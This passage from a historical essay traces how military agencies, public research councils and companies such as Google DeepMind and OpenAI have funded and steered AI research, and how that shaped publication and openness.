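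Computer scientists worried about nuclear war founded CPSR, and Winograd became one of its presidents. In 1984 three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, published a critique of Strategic Computing, arguing that the programme encouraged false confidence in computers for decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic. CPSR did not require its members to refuse military money. Several of its founders worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Their salaries did not depend on the Pentagon, which must have made it easier for them to speak out.

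Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network researcher, left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto in 1987. He has said that he did not want to take military money, which supported most AI research in the United States, and that he disliked the Reagan government's foreign policy. He gave up a post at one of the three best-funded AI departments in the world, but found public funding in Canada for his unfashionable research. That research later became the basis of modern AI, so the United States may have lost more from his move than he did.

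These four cases are weak evidence of how many researchers would have liked to refuse military money. Winograd and Hinton already had strong reputations, and Kuipers had a second subject he could turn to. A graduate student whose supervisor depended on DARPA contracts could refuse only by finding another supervisor. Anyone who left the field to avoid this funding would also be missing from its histories.

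Civilian money became easier to find as the NSF funded more computing research, but the armed forces remained important. In 2007 AAAI, the main American AI association, held a one-day seminar on funding. The programme, *AI Funding Seminar*, lists speakers from three military agencies, one agency that served the intelligence services, and the NSF.

### What the Pentagon asks for

Suchman returned to the subject forty years after the CPSR critique, when she co-wrote the 2024 study of Pentagon grant calls with Widder and a third author. They collected 7,187 documents, used software to search and group them, and read a selection closely. They call the relationship between the Pentagon and researchers "mutual enlistment", in which researchers present their interests as answers to military problems and the military describes its problems in terms of whatever currently excites researchers.

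A 2024 call for basic research under the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invited "blue sky" proposals with no specific product in mind, but the work had to relate to long-term national security. The neuroscience section of the 2016 call included helping soldiers recover from brain injuries. Later versions focused more on using the brain as a model for AI and on connecting soldiers to AI systems.

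Widder also identifies a recurring argument, which the study names "one small problem". In a funding call, the military praises a method for its successes, notes that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix this. In a 2021 call, for example, it praised reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, for its success at games such as chess and Go, then asked whether it would work on practical problems. This keeps researchers on a method they already like while moving them towards the conditions the military cares about.

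Academics influenced the Pentagon just as visibly. Techniques appeared in its funding calls after they had become popular among academics. In 2017 and 2018, the Pentagon criticized deep learning's "crippling fragility" in some calls and prohibited the method in several. A few years later, AI had spread into calls on mathematics and materials science. The Pentagon's early opposition to deep learning, which soon took over the field, suggests that it was not directing AI research.

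The calls show what the Pentagon wanted, but not which proposals it funded or what the winners did with the money. A professor may promise better battlefield sensors in a proposal and then spend three years on pure statistics. The study also presents its examples as indicative, so it can't show how common these patterns are. Its criticism of the calls is sometimes too harsh. For example, it objects that a 2021 call predicted, without evidence, that autonomous systems would carry out many cybersecurity tasks within ten years, but AI agents were doing so within five.

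Sireesh Gururaja, one of the co-authors, acknowledges that the military funds part of his work, though not this study. The Pentagon supplies 42% of all research funding at Carnegie Mellon, where he was based.

### The case for an indulgent patron

Many researchers who took military money remember it as the least restrictive funding they ever had. Minsky claimed that Pentagon funding did less intellectual damage than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have. Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, largely agrees, and describes the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. He also quotes Philip Agre, who trained at MIT and became a critic of the field. Agre wrote that if AI had been a servant of the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master". Agre's opinion carries more weight than Minsky's because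 he had less reason to defend the arrangement.

The Licklider years support this view. The researchers chose their own problems, published what they found and answered to a sponsor who shared their interests. There was also no obvious civilian alternative, since the NSF made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s. Without ARPA, there might have been much less AI research.

But only a few laboratories had this freedom, and it depended on a few officials. It shrank when Roberts gave AI its own budget line and again under Heilmeier, although the laboratories and many of their leaders stayed the same. By the time of the speech programme, ARPA was choosing the problem and the target, though researchers could still choose their methods. Strategic Computing also limited some contractors' choice of methods, because they had to have a machine ready by a set date.

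Widder's account fits these later programmes better, particularly Strategic Computing, in which Kahn got money for general research and Cooper got machines to show to the armed services. It also explains how researchers in the Licklider years could feel entirely free and still be useful to the military, which Minsky's account leaves out. Licklider believed that command and control needed exactly what they wanted to build, so the military rarely had to steer them.

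The two views are partly about different questions. Minsky and Agre asked whether the money changed what researchers did each day, while Widder also asks whom the results would serve. McCarthy's students may have had complete freedom to work on planning, but they had no say in whether the armed forces later used planning software to send troops to the Gulf.

### DARPA's current programmes

DARPA still pays for a wide range of AI research. One of its programmes, Exponentiating Mathematics, began in 2025 and aims to build an AI co-author that can break down problems in pure mathematics and prove useful results. Another, AI Quantified, aims to find mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can and can't do. A third, Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, combines neural networks with the kind of symbolic reasoning that ARPA's first laboratories favoured. In the programme's 2022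 call for proposals, DARPA said that the military needed autonomous systems it could trust, and gave surveillance, logistics and command and control as possible uses.

SABER, which also began in 2025, has a more direct military use. It is meant to create teams that can attack the Pentagon's own AI-enabled weapons and vehicles to find their weaknesses. The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was a public competition to build systems that find and repair software flaws. Its military sponsor required the finalists to release their systems as open source, which is more openness than most AI companies offer.

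Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the competition by giving teams access to their models or computing services. In the 1960s, researchers had gone to ARPA because hardly anyone else could pay for the computers they needed. The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024, which is less than a leading AI company now spends on compute alone. The Pentagon can still shape the work of a professor who needs a grant, but it no longer pays for most of the field and now has to buy much of its AI from companies.

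## University AI research under public grants and industry money

Civilian agencies can redirect research as strongly as military ones can. The Science Research Council, the main sponsor of scientific research at British universities, lost confidence in much of AI in the 1970s after one scientist from outside the field spent two months reviewing it.

### The Lighthill report

Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) explains that the Council had been receiving more and more applications for AI grants and wanted an independent opinion before deciding on them. It chose Sir James Lighthill, a famous hydrodynamicist who claimed no previous acquaintance with AI, according to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*.

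Lighthill sorted the field into three parts. Advanced automation meant machines for particular jobs, such as reading print or assembling products. Brain modelling meant using computers to test theories about the nervous system. He put "building robots" between them, meaning any machine or program that imitated human abilities, such as seeing, using language or solving everyday problems, without doing a useful job. He thought automation and brain modelling had clear aims and some respectable results, though fewer than researchers had promised, while robot building had unclear aims and worse results. Its supporters justified it mainly by what it could contribute to the other two parts, but he thought it contributed too little. Much of what people now call AGI research would have belonged here. Lighthill wrote that a general-purpose problem-solving program, the field's long-term goal, seemed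 "as remote as ever".

Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has 30 options at each step, there are 729 million ways to take six steps, and a computer 900 times faster can look only two steps further ahead in the same time. Lighthill observed that programs coped only when programmers had supplied a great deal of human knowledge about one subject. The best chess programs had reached the level of an English county club player, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had written the rules for evaluating a position. He expected AI to split up as a field as automation moved closer to engineering, and brain modelling closer to psychology and neurobiology.

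Some researchers thought that SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for discussing toy blocks, had already shown this pessimism to be mistaken. Lighthill admired Winograd's thesis and discussed it in a long postscript. But a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the method from being extended to a much wider subject.

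The Council published the survey with comments from four other scientists in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). One of them, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, replied that the middle part of the field was basic research with its own aim, to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. He doubted that automation or brain modelling could flourish without it. Sutherland worked at Sussex, which had one of Britain's two main AI groups, so he was not neutral. But he had a point, because Lighthill had judged this research largely by its usefulness to other fields.

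Lighthill made no detailed spending recommendations, but his report had a large effect. An overview in its online edition describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the Council, which lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody attempted another major programme until September 1982. Sam Work (2016) writes in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* that the report severely curtailed university funding. British researchers who still wanted to work on general-purpose AI had good reason to describe their work as automation or psychology.

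Several of them had told Lighthill they wanted to keep British AI civilian, which he thought called for open argument. Where armed forces paid for research, as in the United States, scientists tended to hide their disagreements, hoping to protect the total budget. He believed a poorer country could not afford this.

He was right that general systems able to learn from a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the 20th century, and he refused to look beyond it. He expected success to come from specialised programs full of human expertise, but the methods that eventually worked are general ones that learn from data. His advice still partly favoured those methods, because neural networks came under brain modelling, which he wanted the Council to support.

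### What professors give up

A professor today can usually choose her own problems and publish what she finds. But she has to apply for grants, earns much less than a company would pay her, and has little compute.

The shortage of compute is fairly new. Before 2012, according to *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), nearly all AI researchers used the same general-purpose chips, so they competed mainly on ideas. Deep learning then moved to graphics processors, and later to chips that companies designed for themselves. The compute used in modern AI research began to double every 3.4 months instead of every two years. At that rate, a professor who matched the leaders at the start of a three-year grant would need about 1,500 times as much compute to match them at the end. Such growth couldn't last, but it left universities far behind. The paper cites an estimate of $35 million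 for training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The world's largest robotics laboratory, at Carnegie Mellon, had an annual budget of $90 million, less than the cost of training three such programs.

Public grants for AI research are small compared with company spending. Chesterman and Loy report that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. In 2024 companies produced 90% of the AI models that Stanford's AI Index counted as notable, leaving at most 10% for universities.

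Governments have begun to offer shared compute. The United States is piloting the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource and launched the Genesis Mission in late 2025. Britain has the Isambard-AI supercomputer, and European countries share machines such as LUMI through the EuroHPC programme. These resources are large by academic standards, but many research groups have to share them, while a company can devote a whole data centre to one model.

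About 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, according to a 2023 article in *Science* that Houssard (2025) cites in *Towards Industrial Convergence*. Companies also recruit established academics. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018.

The 70% does not show that most new PhDs preferred industry. If a professor trains ten PhD students during her career and the number of professorships stays the same, only one of the ten can replace her. The other nine have to find other work, even if they wanted to stay. Counting how many people turn down a professorship for a company job, or the reverse, would be a better test of preference.

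### Twelve researchers explain their choices

In the summer of 2016, Work interviewed twelve machine-learning researchers at universities and companies in the United States, Canada and Britain for about half an hour each. Interviewees suggested other people to approach, so many of the twelve probably shared contacts. Work warns against treating them as representative.

Researchers in both sectors gave freedom as a main reason for their choice, but they meant different things by it. One at a company said that business interests put less pressure on the direction of research than academia had, where researchers constantly needed papers to support the next grant application. Another was leaving a company for a university because the company had turned to outside clients and shorter projects, and expected more freedom but also more worry about money. A third had belonged to a group of well-known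 researchers at a very rich company, which later laid off the whole group. This researcher could get almost anything at the company but had to ask the boss for it, whereas being a professor meant having far less but deciding how to spend it.

Interviewees in both sectors disliked military funding. One had worked at a non-profit that took military money, and said this contributed to their decision to leave for a company. Cases like this, in which dislike of a sponsor helped change where someone worked, are rare in this subject. Another interviewee thought military money had become secondary because companies were spending so much more. Some work suggests that researchers may feel freer to object now that they have alternatives. This is plausible, since most of the Americans who refused military money in earlier decades had another source of funding.

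Almost none of the twelve worried that companies were draining universities of talent. Half pointed out that there were too few academic posts anyway, and one compared academia to a Ponzi scheme. Most expected that companies would eventually lose interest and many researchers would return to universities. Ten years later, companies are spending far more on AI.

The interviewees disagreed about whether companies were influencing academic research. One academic complained that reviewers now rejected papers for not including experiments on Atari games, which DeepMind had made popular. A researcher in industry thought that company interest had changed the course of very few academic projects. Many interviewees who had moved to companies said they were still working on much the same problems. This suggests that the companies had hired people who were already doing the work they wanted done. But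 people may not notice gradual changes in their own interests, and those a company had pushed into other work might be reluctant to admit it.

### Who gets published

Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019 to measure how deep learning changed participation in AI research. Ten of the conferences were in areas of AI that deep learning transformed after 2012, when a deep learning program won ImageNet, an image recognition contest, with results that surprised the field.

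Ahmed and Wahed used the other 47 conferences to estimate what would have happened at the ten AI conferences without deep learning. Their method, generalised synthetic control, finds a weighted mix of those 47 that closely matches an AI conference's record before 2012, then projects that mix forward and compares it with what happened. If the mix predicted 30 company papers at a conference in 2018 and there were 80, the estimated effect for that year would be 50 papers.

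"The De-democratization of AI" (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) estimates that the largest technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they would have without deep learning. The 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more, while universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer. These figures are relative to predicted output without deep learning, so the lower-ranked universities may still have published more than they did before 2012.

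The comparison is sound only if deep learning had little effect on the other 47 conferences. If companies moved researchers into AI from other parts of computer science, those conferences lost company papers, and the estimate of 44 is too high. The change is also hard to attribute to compute in particular, because large companies also had more data and could pay higher salaries. An analysis of the papers' wording found that large technology companies published more on deep learning than universities did, which any of these advantages could explain.

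Companies also worked with universities rather than only displacing them. Across all 57 conferences, the average meeting had about 28 papers written jointly by companies and universities and nine by companies alone. The joint papers came disproportionately from top universities.

### The range of topics

These counts show who took part in AI research, but not whether it became narrower. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) searched for AI papers among 1.84 million articles on arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication. They used software to group words that tended to appear in the same abstracts into topics, then removed the vague topics, which left 557.

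They measured diversity in three ways. One, the Rao-Stirling index, adds up *pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ* for every pair of topics, where *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the two topics' shares of the research and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between them. Two topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose half of a laboratory's work is on recognising images and half is on recognising video, and the distance between the two topics is 0.2. The index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05. If the laboratory worked on proving theorems instead of recognising video, and the distance were 0.9, the index would be 0.225.

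On this index and a related one, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012, stopped rising around 2017, and had not clearly fallen by 2020, when the data end. Papers with company authors were less diverse than the rest on all three measures, even when Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of the same size.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues studied 188 organisations between 2018 and 2020, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies' research was usually less diverse across nine versions of the analysis, but the difference was significant at the 5% level in only two. The published table marks all nine as significant at the 10% level, but five of the t-values are too small. The organisations with the narrowest research included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, although the individual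 estimates are very uncertain.

Companies concentrated on language, recommendation systems, advertising and the hardware for deep learning. Academics did relatively more work on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics. Houssard found a similar difference in a later sample of about 9,250 papers with public code. Teams made up only of academics covered a wider range of topics than company teams, and mixed teams resembled company teams.

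Klinger and colleagues worry that a field can commit to one design too early and struggle to change later. One of their examples is nuclear power, where early military demand favoured a type of reactor less suitable for civilian use. Deep learning has since achieved far more than its critics in 2020 expected, so concentrating on it looks like a good bet. It is unclear whether the bet had to be so large, because nobody knows what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same money.

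### Citations and publishing habits

Company money may also affect which papers other researchers read. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified their funders from the acknowledgements. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The table gives their results for papers from 2018 to 2022. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the papers have at least *h* citations each.

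| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | h-index | Average age of cited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 5.08 years |

The median company-funded paper had almost twice as many citations as the median paper with public or non-profit funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% in the other groups. These percentages appear to be each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, which favours small groups. For example, a group of 100 papers with an h-index of 10 gets 10%. If another 100 papers with the same citation counts are added, the h-index reaches 20 only if the ten best papers in each set have at least 20 citations each. Otherwise the percentage falls, even though the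 papers are no worse. The medians don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

Even the medians don't show that company funding causes papers to be cited more. Companies may fund researchers who are already famous or topics that are popular. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and take it to explain 13.3% of the variation. The share explained is the square of the correlation, so it is under 2%.

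They also conclude that company-funded research is insular, because it cites other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average. But publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own groups even more. Company-funded papers cited work that was about seven weeks newer than the work cited in publicly funded papers, and three and a half months newer than that cited in unfunded ones. These gaps are so small that they could come from a few fast-moving topics.

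The acknowledgements do not always show who paid. Company employees have little reason to thank their employer for their salaries, so some of the "unfunded" papers were probably written inside companies. The sample also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because it was missing from the database.

Houssard looked at whether academics were adopting companies' habits as well as their topics. Purely academic teams, who wrote about 80% of the papers in his sample, still behaved quite differently from companies, while mixed teams were closer to companies in several respects. Of the purely academic papers, 23% were formally published, compared with 14% of papers from mixed teams and 5% of those from companies. Companies put more effort into making their code easy for others to use. Mixed teams had the most citations and the most popular code, which gives academics a good reason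 to join them.

This doesn't show that company partners changed what the academics did. A professor who works on recommendation systems will find a company partner more easily than one who works on theorem proving, so mixed teams would resemble companies even if nobody had changed topic. Houssard also included only papers with public code, so he could not compare academic work with the companies' secret work.

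### Capture or a division of labour

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argue that large technology companies distort academic research to suit their needs. They say companies use research funding to improve their public image, to influence universities' events and decisions, to affect the questions individual scientists ask (steering), and to find academics who are already receptive (selection). Gnewuch and Ruas cite the Abdallas' finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to these companies.

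Such ties matter most in research that might criticise the companies. Holman and Bruner argue that a company could bias the field just by funding its milder critics. But the 59% could have an innocent explanation, since many leading AI researchers have worked for a technology company at some point and a team of several authors will often include one.

The opposing view is that companies and universities do different jobs. Chesterman and Loy argue that universities should stop trying to compete with companies on the most advanced systems. They say universities should instead study questions too long-term or unprofitable for companies, such as rare diseases and languages with little digital text, and check whether claims about AI are reliable. One of Work's interviewees at a company also said that academics should take on big ideas with no obvious financial motive.

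Klinger's data fit a division of labour fairly well, since academics did more research on medicine and law and companies did more on advertising and hardware. The purely academic teams in Houssard's sample are also evidence against the idea that companies have captured the whole field. But the top universities, which collaborate most with companies, were among those studying the narrowest range of topics.

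A division of labour also works only if universities can do their part. Work's interviewees recognised that ideas without commercial value were hard to fund. Chesterman and Loy acknowledge that academics can't properly check systems whose data and design are secret. They also cite evidence that companies' safety research concentrates on testing and alignment before release and gives less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Academics could fill that gap, but they would need access to the systems and to records of how people use them.

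If building the most capable AI systems is left to companies, academics can study AGI, criticise it and contribute ideas, but the companies decide what to build.

### Telling selection from steering

None of these studies can separate selection from steering, because they compare groups of papers instead of following the same researchers before and after they took company money. A better study would use the scores that reviewers gave to proposals in a company's grant programme. Professors who narrowly won a grant should be similar to those who narrowly missed one, so researchers could compare the two groups' papers for several years before and after the decision.

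Suppose that 50% of the papers by professors who narrowly won a grant were on language models before the award and 60% were afterwards, while the share for those who narrowly lost rose from 50% to 58%. The grants then steered the winners by about two percentage points, the difference between the two increases. If only 30% of the papers by professors who never applied were on language models before the award, the selection effect would be 20 points, far larger than the steering effect.

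The study would still fail to detect some of the funders' influence, because professors may change their plans to make a proposal attractive whether or not they win the money. Even professors who never apply for company money may have to change their work if a reviewer insists on experiments that only companies used to run. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing fields that companies entered at different times.

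A lottery for public compute could help show whether a lack of compute keeps academics away from the topics companies work on. If one of the new schemes had more qualified applicants than it could serve, it could choose among them at random and record what winners and losers worked on afterwards. If the winners moved towards the companies' topics and the losers did not, a lack of compute had probably been holding many academics back.

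## DeepMind and OpenAI: AGI research inside companies

DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build AGI with private money while limiting what their funders could do with the result. DeepMind relied on a contract with the company that bought it, and OpenAI started as a non-profit. Neither arrangement lasted in its original form, and both laboratories now publish much less about their main work than they used to.

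### Why DeepMind's founders chose a company

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had designed video games before taking a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. In *From academia to industry*, Legg describes leaving academia to create agents with general intelligence by combining machine learning with systems neuroscience, the study of how the brain's networks work. This project would have been awkward for a university because the two subjects usually belong to different departments and few grant reviewers in 2010 took AGI seriously.

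Hassabis has said he would have found a way to work on AI in academia if he had to, but he wanted people from many fields in one place, with plenty of computers. His model was Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. In the Nobel Prize's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), an interviewer asked whether it mattered that DeepMind was not a university. He didn't think so. Research like his cost a lot of money, and he saw no reason not to take that money from the private sector.

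The comparison with Bell Labs is a little flattering to Google. AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, and a 1956 settlement with the government required it to license its existing patents to others. Google's search business was similarly rich, but Google had no such obligation.

Private money was scarce at first. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson, reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel. The founders took no salary. They wanted a program to learn the Atari game Pong from only the 20,000 pixels on the screen, but for months it failed to win a point. Hassabis told an audience at Stanford, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026), that he began to wonder whether they were 10 or 20 years too early. If they had been, the company would have run out of money before the research could succeed, a risk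 that a professor with a permanent post would not have faced.

### The terms of the sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to Hodson. Hassabis had turned down a higher offer from Facebook and knew he was in some ways underselling the company, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). He said he chose Google mostly for its computing power. Hodson says Hassabis didn't need to sell, since DeepMind had cash and a plan to fund its research by making games. This is fairly good evidence that he cared more about compute than the price, although his own shares were worth around £100 million.

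DeepMind stayed in London as a separate unit. Hassabis said in a 2015 interview that Google had also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. A third condition was an ethics board, which *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported at the time.

The board's powers came from a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to Hodson's source, it gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created. Another source told him that all three founders were members, but DeepMind did not publish the members' names and declined to give The Guardian any details. Nick Bostrom defended the silence, saying it was more important for a board dealing with long-term questions to be good than to be quick. He could not think of another small group that had set up such a check on a large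 buyer.

As Hodson describes it, the agreement protected something that did not exist yet and left Google free to take over the rest. In 2016 DeepMind set up a health division under Suleyman to build software that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Suleyman promised never to link patient data to Google's accounts, products or services, and appointed an independent panel to review the work. In November 2018 Google took the division into its own health business, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said no contract would move without the hospital's consent. One panel member had already left, reportedly because he thought the panel was window-dressing, a view its chairman disputed.

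Hassabis and Suleyman had meanwhile been trying to take all of DeepMind out of Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, which says that they got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion and that lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years. The founders reportedly wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's because they thought no single company should control such a powerful technology. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* describes a 2021 Wall Street Journal report that they had failed.

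They had little to bargain with. Google owned all the shares, and DeepMind had lost £282 million in 2017 even after charging other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, £54 million for its services. At that rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted less than three years. Hassabis's best argument was probably that his staff were more loyal to him than to Google and might leave with him.

The military condition did not last either. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models, which DeepMind builds, on classified networks, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

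### From games and proteins to Gemini

DeepMind chose its early problems mainly for what they could teach it about general intelligence. Games came first because they are self-contained and have a clear score. In 2016, its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul, and Hassabis started the AlphaFold project as soon as the team got home. AlphaFold's task was to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Like Go, the problem had a clear measure of success and too many possibilities to search one by one. AlphaFold had only about 150,000 known structures to learn from.

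After AlphaFold succeeded, DeepMind published the method and put predictions for 200 million proteins in a free database. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that one company could have explored only a small fraction of the uses. He also said it was right to give something back, because biologists had built and shared the training data over 50 years. He said Google's executives easily agreed to the release.

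DeepMind was less generous with AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules and is therefore more useful for designing drugs. DeepMind withheld the code when it published the paper in May 2024. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Hassabis also runs, was already using the system. Many scientists protested, and DeepMind released the code for academic use six months later. Google may have found it easy to share AlphaFold 2 partly because it had less to lose by doing so.

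OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 threatened Google's search business. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby that this was "wartime", as quoted in *Book review*, an essay on the biography. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. He told Fortune that even Google did not have enough compute for two frontier projects. Former employees told Sifted that it was unclear how the merger would affect people whose research was far from any product.

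DeepMind's reassignment of its researchers is strong evidence that a corporate sponsor can steer research. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors within a year, some to Gemini and others to projects in genomics, enzyme design or nuclear fusion. A former engineer told Nolan that everyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

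In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory day to day from California, reports directly to Google's chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving to Google's headquarters. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

DeepMind's early freedom was much like the freedom ARPA gave its favourite laboratories in the 1960s. It depended on one sympathetic patron, Google's co-founder Larry Page, and on a parent company with no serious rival in AI.

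### Publication review at Google

By 2019, DeepMind's researchers were complaining about the layers of approval they needed before submitting a paper. Hodson reports that DeepMind was worried about scaring the public with the prospect of AGI. In 2020, Google asked Timnit Gebru, one of its AI ethics researchers, to withdraw a paper on the ethics of large language models. Fortune (2020) reported that Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff the paper did not meet the company's standards. Gebru left Google, and the two sides disputed whether she had resigned.

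Google still let its researchers publish most of their papers. Dean's department published nearly 500 after 2019, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. In 2017 it had published a paper describing the transformer, the network design OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. In February 2023 Dean told his staff to hold off on sharing their work. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reports that the new policy let researchers publish a paper only after Google had had the chance to use its findings in products.

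In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The newspaper's sources, seven current and former DeepMind scientists, described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind also held back papers that made Google's models look weak or exposed flaws in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

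Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, suggests that the new rules made DeepMind less appealing. In mid-2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 the ratio was two to one. But over the same period DeepMind fell behind its rivals, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares that might rise sharply in value when the companies went public. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the latest year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Both companies also keep the training details of their best models secret, so few of these people can have moved mainly to publish such details.

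### OpenAI's promise to publish

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded the non-profit OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they feared Google would dominate AI after buying DeepMind. In its founding announcement, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

Less than a month later, Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote in an email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing everything was still the right policy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to the email, which OpenAI published in 2024 after he had sued the company.

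OpenAI had no products or investors when Sutskever wrote this email, so commercial pressure alone can't explain its later secrecy. The email also suggests that the founders promised the public and potential hires more openness than they expected to maintain. Since many scientists accept lower pay to be able to publish, the promise must have helped a small non-profit compete with Google for staff.

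In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, and that sharing safety and policy research would become more important. The charter did not give competition as a reason for publishing less.

### From a non-profit to a company

The founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but by OpenAI's later account the non-profit raised only about $135 million. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company because it expected to spend billions on compute and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Any returns above investors' caps would go to the non-profit, whose board kept legal control of the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

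The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Some no doubt trusted Altman more than the board, but employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale at risk. The board had the legal power that DeepMind's founders never got from Google, but it could not make its decision stand when nearly the whole staff opposed it.

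In October 2025 OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors, but it owns only about 26% of the shares, with a right to more if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. The change also removed the caps on investors' profits. The non-profit would have received all profits beyond those caps, but now its share is about 26%, so the public would receive much less of the gain if AGI proved enormously profitable.

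The agreement at the time also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which academics could not see. Those rights were to last until 2030, or until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI.

### What OpenAI withheld

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI published a paper on the method but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built and released a copy using about $50,000 worth of computing.

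OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. The 2020 paper gave the model's size and design, but outsiders could use it only through a paid service. This let OpenAI cut off people who misused the model, as the company pointed out, and it also brought in money.

The GPT-4 report of March 2023 gave no details of the model's size, design, data or training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past, because it made no sense to give away something as powerful as AGI. But he said that for the moment safety was a less important reason for withholding details than competition.

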